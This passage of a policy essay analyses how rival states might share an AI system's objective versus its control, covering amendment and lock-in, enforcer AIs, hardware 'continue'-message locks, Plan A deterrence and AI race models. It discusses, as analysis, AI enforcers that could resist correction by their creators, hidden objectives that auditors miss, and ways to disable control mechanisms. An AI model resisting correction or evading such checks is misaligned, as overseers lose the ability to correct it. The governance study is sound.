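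A machine can fill some gaps in its objective by learning, without a formal amendment, and Critch expects machines to learn their principals' utility functions anyway. But the states would still have to agree on who may teach the machine after launch and what it should do when a new lesson contradicts an old one.

### Amendment or lock-in

If the states can amend or halt the system, the compromise depends on how they share that power, because a state that holds it alone can rewrite the weights. But if the states cannot amend or halt the system, nobody can restore the water to the river.

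An uncorrectable error might last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions of years. An institution run by such systems could store its goals in many places, so that no local disaster destroyed them, and repair copying errors automatically. It would not face the deaths of leaders or the generational changes that have altered human governments.

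Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They also see a case for some stability, for example to protect basic human rights. They think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Rival states could accept that principle and still disagree about who gets to vote.

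### Joint consent, review dates and limits

A middle course is to require both states to approve every change. This stops either state from rewriting the objective alone, and it works well for correcting mistakes that hurt both. In the river case in the table, A and B would both gain from the correction, so both should approve it.

Joint consent works less well when a mistake helps one side. Suppose only B cares about the river, so A's utility is the square root of the water its plants receive. When the system drains the river, A's utility rises from 5.5 to 6.7 and B's falls from 11.0 to 6.7. A would veto a return to the original division, but it might accept an amendment that took water for the river only from B's battery plants. The best such amendment leaves 22.5 units for B's plants and 22.5 for the river, raising B's utility to 9.5. B would still be worse off than before the system started,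 and A would keep its gain. Joint consent thus gives whoever benefits from an omission a strong position in negotiating its correction.

The states must also decide who can halt the system. If both must agree to a halt, either one can keep a dangerous system running. If either can order a halt alone, it can also use that power to bargain. Suppose the system produces 100, and settling a bet has left A with 80 and B with 20. B can threaten to stop the system, which would leave both with nothing. If their utilities work like money, Nash's rule then gives an even split, which undoes the bet. The states could limit halts to a short period or require evidence of danger, but requiring evidence means they must agree on who judges it.

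Fixed review dates let both sides correct mistakes without leaving the terms always open to change, but each state will judge the agreement partly by how strong it expects to be at the review. Suppose states A and B share a system that will produce the same amount every year for ten years and that nobody can seize. They divide the output equally until the review, but by then A's own programme will be strong enough for it to insist on 70% of the rest. If the review comes after five years, B receives half the output for five years and 30% for the next five, or 40% overall, which just matches what it expects from a war. If the review comes after four years, B's overall share falls to 38%, and it will not sign.

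The review's outcome also depends on what happens if the states reach no new agreement. If the old objective continues, the state it favours has no reason to compromise. If the existing agreement expires instead, the state with the better alternative can demand new terms.

Scheduling reviews by date may also be a mistake. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, describes the view that AI could transform technology too quickly for people to deliberate at length or supervise the process. A review every five years would then come too late. The states could instead hold a review whenever the system passed a test of ability or used a certain amount of computing power.

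The parties can also limit what an amendment can do. The United States Constitution, for instance, allows amendments but protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to give it up. Two states could likewise let a joint commission correct omissions by majority vote but forbid it to reduce either state's guaranteed minimum. Protecting the weights alone would not be enough, because adding the river to the objective changes how much water each state's plants receive even though the weights of A and B stay the same.

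The states need not settle everything at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could first aim to stay stable for a few decades and extend this period as its members became more certain of what they wanted. A trial period would give rivals time to find omissions before they made the objective hard to change. It would also give a state that expected to grow stronger a reason to prolong it.

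They also suggest that an institution's designers could reduce the need for amendments by discussing difficult cases at length with an AI system and then storing a copy of it as a judge. When an unforeseen case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, unchanged since the founding. It could also present the facts to several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer. A majority vote would reduce random errors. If three copies each had an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But if all three had learned the same bias in favour of A, voting would not correct it. And if the designers later changed their minds for good reasons, the judge would still give the answer they would have given at the start.

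### An AI that enforces the agreement

Finnveden and colleagues propose, somewhat speculatively, a possible solution to the commitment problems that Fearon described. Parties with different values could design AI systems that pursue a compromise between them, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. No party would have to trust another's promises, because the systems would prevent a breach.

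In the example of the host, such a machine would lower A's chance of success. If it could defend itself well enough to cut that chance from 90% to 10%, A would expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 from an attack. A would then keep the agreement even if bet-settling left it with nothing.

An enforcer also differs from the trusted third party that Dai could not find when only two groups remained, because the two groups would build the enforcer themselves. Dai's merging AIs avoid the commitment problem more completely, because neither keeps any means of breaking the agreement. States that keep their armies would need an enforcer strong enough to resist those armies.

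The proposal makes demanding assumptions. The designers must be able to give the machine the goal they intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling humans, although they suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. The machine must also keep its goal while it learns, which is uncertain if AI systems store their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions, as humans seem to. Finally, the machine needs enough power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could last millions of years, but they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and let it defend itself. Their argument shows at most that such an institution is feasible, and they do not claim that governments would choose to build one.

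The machine would also have to detect preparations for an attack. In one arrangement they consider, an AI system monitors each person on Earth. They estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, monitoring eight billion people 24 hours a day would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output. They expect the price of computing to fall substantially, and think far less surveillance would probably be enough. An enforcer would mainly have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength.

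Shulman and Armstrong describe another kind of enforcement. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to impose safety rules on everyone and slow further development. This could prevent a dangerous race, but the winners would set the rules, whereas a compromise objective is supposed to give the losing side a share too. Shulman and Armstrong also warn that a single nation's monopoly on such AI could have permanent consequences, possibly including totalitarian rule.

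The period before the enforcer can defend itself is a particular problem for rivals, because they would be moving valuable resources into a machine that one of them could still seize. Suppose they transfer 100 units in stages, and A would forfeit whatever had not yet arrived if it attacked. Suppose also that an attack has a 90% chance of success and that A would lose 20 units by fighting. When the machine holds 20 units, A expects 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 from attacking. Its half of the completed project is worth 50, so it waits. Once the machine holds more than about 78 units, A does better to attack. The machine would have to be able to defend itself before then, and the states would have to give it that ability while they were still unsure whether it served them both.

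A less powerful machine might be enough for some agreements, such as a system that erases itself when it detects tampering. If this worked 80% of the time, A's chance of a successful seizure would fall from 90% to 18%, and an attempt would no longer be worthwhile. But a false alarm would destroy the system for both states, and a state that had lost its bets could threaten to set off the alarm on purpose.

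An enforcer strong enough to stop A or B from breaking the agreement could also stop both of them from correcting it. A and B could instruct the enforcer to accept any change they both approve, but it would then have to tell whether B had consented freely or because A had threatened to attack. In a footnote, Finnveden and colleagues mention a related conflict for an institution that aims to keep its power, obey a population's wishes, and interfere little with what the population thinks and does. If new technology led the population to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of those aims. The designers of a shared system would have to decide in advance which aim it should give up.

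## Sharing the objective compared with sharing control

Two states that do not want a machine strong enough to overrule them both could share control of a weaker one. They would decide together when it runs, where its chips are kept and who may change it. The better a share in the machine's objective can replace a share in control, the less they need such arrangements.

### The argument for substitution

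The argument that dividing the objective can replace dividing control has five premises. Many objections to these premises also apply to shared control, though some apply less strongly.

1. The parties care about what the system brings about, not about who runs it. This is false of a state that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival. Other states value control as insurance against mistakes that nobody has foreseen. Shared control provides that insurance, but a state that wants to dominate will reject it too.
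2. An objective can represent what each party wants. However, governments leave things out, and an election can change what a government wants. Shared control has less trouble with this, because officials can decide each case as it arises without writing down a utility function.
3. The parties can agree on weights. Each has a reason to exaggerate what it could do alone, and the leader will ask for more. Shared control leads to the same quarrel, since the parties must divide votes, vetoes or chips.
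4. Each party can check that the system pursues the agreed objective. Auditors cannot yet read an objective from a trained network, and they often miss a hidden one. Under shared control, the parties mainly check chips, buildings and who can give commands. This is easier, but the tools are unfinished.
5. The agreement will last. The host may seize the system, and sealing it against interference would make its errors permanent. Agreements on shared control break down as well. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, points out that Russia and the United States kept nuclear arms treaties going for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. But parties that share control keep some means of responding to a breach.

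Checking the system and enforcing the agreement both require some control. If the system runs in state A's territory, state B cannot audit it without access, and B cannot deter A from retraining it without some way to shut down the chips it runs on or punish A. With a shared objective, the two states might not have to negotiate every decision, but B would still need some control to protect its share.

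Shared control cannot replace a shared objective either. States that jointly control a machine still have to tell it what to do, and without an agreed rule they must bargain over every task.

### Joint authorisation

Under joint authorisation, no party can run the system alone. The states could require approval from both for a launch, each training run or even each action. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes one technical form, from a proposed agreement between the United States and China. American AI chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States.

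The same lock could protect a shared system. If A tried to retrain the machine in secret and B found out, B would stop sending messages, leaving A with idle chips. But the lock has to keep working in hardware that A can physically reach, and Forethought warns that a state planning to cheat could disable such mechanisms beforehand.

Joint authorisation can also cause deadlock. Suppose the states must approve 50 tasks a year. If they disagree about five of them and each dispute stops the system for two weeks, they lose ten weeks of work, almost a fifth of the year. A system with an agreed objective could settle these disputes immediately. A veto also gives more bargaining power to the state that needs the system less, because that state can wait longer.

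### Separate systems and a joint laboratory

If each state builds and runs its own system, neither can block the other. But both pay for the same research, and each fears falling behind. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that the United States and China share the research but keep the finished systems separate.

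The United States and China would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and fund the merged laboratory well enough to stay ahead of every competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, about equally. Otherwise the same model could make one country far stronger, since a country with 1/10,000 of the other's computing power could run only 1/10,000 as many copies.

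Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because the civilian uses of AI are too valuable to give up. They also doubt that a promise to share their best models would work between the countries, because either one could develop a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. The joint laboratory is meant to solve this by staying at the frontier, so it fails if a secret project overtakes it.

This proposal divides benefits and control but leaves the objectives separate. Two countries with equally strong machines have less reason to fear each other, and neither has to trust that the other's machine will serve its interests. But the American and Chinese versions would still take opposite sides in a territorial dispute. The commentary also gives no rule for disagreements inside the laboratory, such as whether to train a riskier model.

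Countries that ran a joint laboratory or placed staff in each other's laboratories could not take back what they had learned from each other. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, one reader suggested placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and American ones in Chinese laboratories. Another replied that if researchers then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and could run such systems in secret.

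### Power to disable the other side's hardware

Rivals can also restrain each other by threatening each other's AI systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. Goldstein and Salib note that experts dispute whether a state could disable a rival's AI by force without starting a full-scale war.

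Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, makes this power part of an agreement between the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under it, superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
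2. They find the existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect.

The parties then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

Under a plan co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If one country detected a breach, it would destroy the other's data centres and stop sending "continue" messages. The aim is to remove the computing power that the countries added after signing. According to the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the third-country sites would let a state destroy this hardware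 without bloodshed or a world war.

Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but worries about what happens if nobody carries out the threat. The deal pauses software progress while the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

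B's threat to destroy the data centres if A breaks the deal may not be credible. If B carries it out, A retaliates and B is left with 20. If B races instead, it has a 30% chance of winning 100 and otherwise gets nothing. Racing is therefore worth 30 on average, so B would race. B prefers destruction only if it thinks a race has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone, because racing is then worth less than 20. Forethought points out that presidents change and that public support for a pause may fade. The countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

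A third power complicates the threat further. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could not reach itself.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, objects that Plan A covers the destruction of hardware at length but includes almost nothing about settling disagreements before that point. In one scene from the plan, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without a better procedure for resolving such disputes.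 It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still be better than the present situation, and that he would accept a better decision procedure if somebody proposed one that worked. A compromise objective could supply part of that procedure, for example by setting how much added risk a given economic benefit justifies. But the regulators in this scene also disagree about how large the risk is, so they would need a way to handle conflicting beliefs.

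Another criticism is that neither country may be able to keep its side of the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes America can direct industry as China does and that China is as open to audits as America is.

### Comparing the arrangements

The entries in this table are judgements about how each arrangement would work, not measurements.

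| Arrangement | Waste from duplication | Risk of deadlock | Exposure to betrayal | Need for verification | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system with a shared objective | Low | Low after launch | High for the state that does not host it | Very high: the learned objective, the chips and secret projects | Low once the system can defend itself |
| One system under joint authorisation | Low | High | Moderate: a state may break the lock or copy the system | High: the lock, copies and secret projects | High: either state can withhold approval |
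| Joint laboratory, two national versions | Low for research, higher for deployment | Moderate: disputes inside the laboratory | Moderate: a state may improve its version in secret | High: shares of computing power and secret projects | Moderate: the states can separate but keep the shared knowledge |
| Separate systems, no agreement | High | None | Low, since neither entrusts anything to the other | None, though each will spy on the other | High, since there is nothing to undo |
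| Separate systems, each able to disable the other's | High | High when the states disagree about what to allow | High if a state strikes first or cheats undetected | High: the location and use of almost all chips | Low: reversal destroys much of both economies |

Among the arrangements that involve an agreement, a shared objective has the lowest risk of deadlock and, like joint authorisation, wastes little on duplication. But it does badly on betrayal and irreversible mistakes, which are probably the two dangers that rivals fear most. Separate systems without an agreement look safe in several columns because the table omits the danger of a race.

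### How a shared objective could slow a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

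A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. These effects balance when

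*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this figure is above 1. If everyone knows all the capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

With two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
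|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

A compromise objective could lower enmity by making defeat less bad. Suppose each state values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0.2, so enmity is 0.8. Now suppose they agree that whoever finishes first will give its machine an objective that counts both sides' goals. Success is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.6 to the loser. Losing is three quarters as good as winning, so enmity falls to 0.25. If each state knows both states' capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 59% to 23%. If winning and losing were worth the same to each state, neither would have a reason to cut safety to win.

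The states can do this without sharing a machine, as long as each trusts the other to keep the promise after winning. If each sees only a 50% chance that the winner will keep it, winning is worth 0.9 on average and losing is worth 0.4. Enmity is then 0.56 and the risk is 45%. Armstrong and colleagues list "agreeing to common aims" as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging into joint projects. A merger ends the race if there are only two teams.

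Sharing the benefits can have a similar effect. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a rule that the winning firm must give a share τ of its profits to good causes. If *d* measures how bad the firms consider such a gift, from 0 (as good as their own profit) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), enmity becomes

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × *d*).

If enmity starts at 1, the winner gives away 80% and *d* is 0.25, enmity falls to 0.25. Bova and colleagues find that some rules of this kind could in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off, if the firms agree before a leader emerges. They also warn that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct legal proceedings against it. States that mainly want income or other divisible benefits may therefore be able to slow a race without changing the machine's objective.

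These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that every team has the same enmity and chooses its safety level once, that precautions always slow a team down, that one team wins everything that matters, and that a disaster is equally bad for all. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe states that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser, a mutual pause becomes stable even if the states consider a loss of control less harmful. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

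Rivals might also slow down without sharing anything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and risk a common disaster when the leading system gets ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both keep pace with safety research. Both then do better by holding back if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year. In the model, only holding back is stable when the risk is high. When the risk is intermediate, the firms may either hold back or race, because each may race if it expects the other to.

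In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. The difference is probably due to timing. If a team sets its safety level only once, it can use news of a close rival just to decide how much risk to take, while firms that keep adjusting their speed can also use such news to detect cheating and respond to it.

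### Combining a shared objective with joint control

The states could give a shared objective to a system with a narrow task and keep joint control over it. Critch and Russell's joint security system would suit this design. The states could measure damage to their networks in money and require both states to approve any change to the system's code. A list of protected networks is easier to complete than a list of everything a government values, although the states would still have to agree on how to price damage. The host would also have less to gain from seizing such a system.

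Forethought suggests giving highly reliable AI systems another narrow task, enforcing Plan A itself. They would detect violations and bomb data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible because a government could not back out of a strike. But if such a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 31%. Requiring joint authorisation would prevent some mistaken strikes, but it would also let a cheating state block strikes against itself.

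The states could also start with shared control and adopt a shared objective later. In Alexander's account of Plan A, the two countries keep control of AI systems while researchers learn how to align them. Around 2040, they give AI systems they can trust some powers, including a veto over launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. This order gives the states time to learn how to check an objective before they depend on it, but the agreement on control has to last until then.

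In 2017, Critch and Russell listed treaties and joint ventures among the possible uses of their theorem. Recent calls from AI companies have focused on the pace of development. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Slowing development would not by itself change whose goals each company's systems pursue.

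Plan A comes closer to a compromise objective in its later stages. Alexander expects each country would probably give AI systems its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the systems would then bargain over conflicts. He describes this bargaining as "incomprehensible", so governments would have to rely on their own AI systems to tell them whether they got a fair share.
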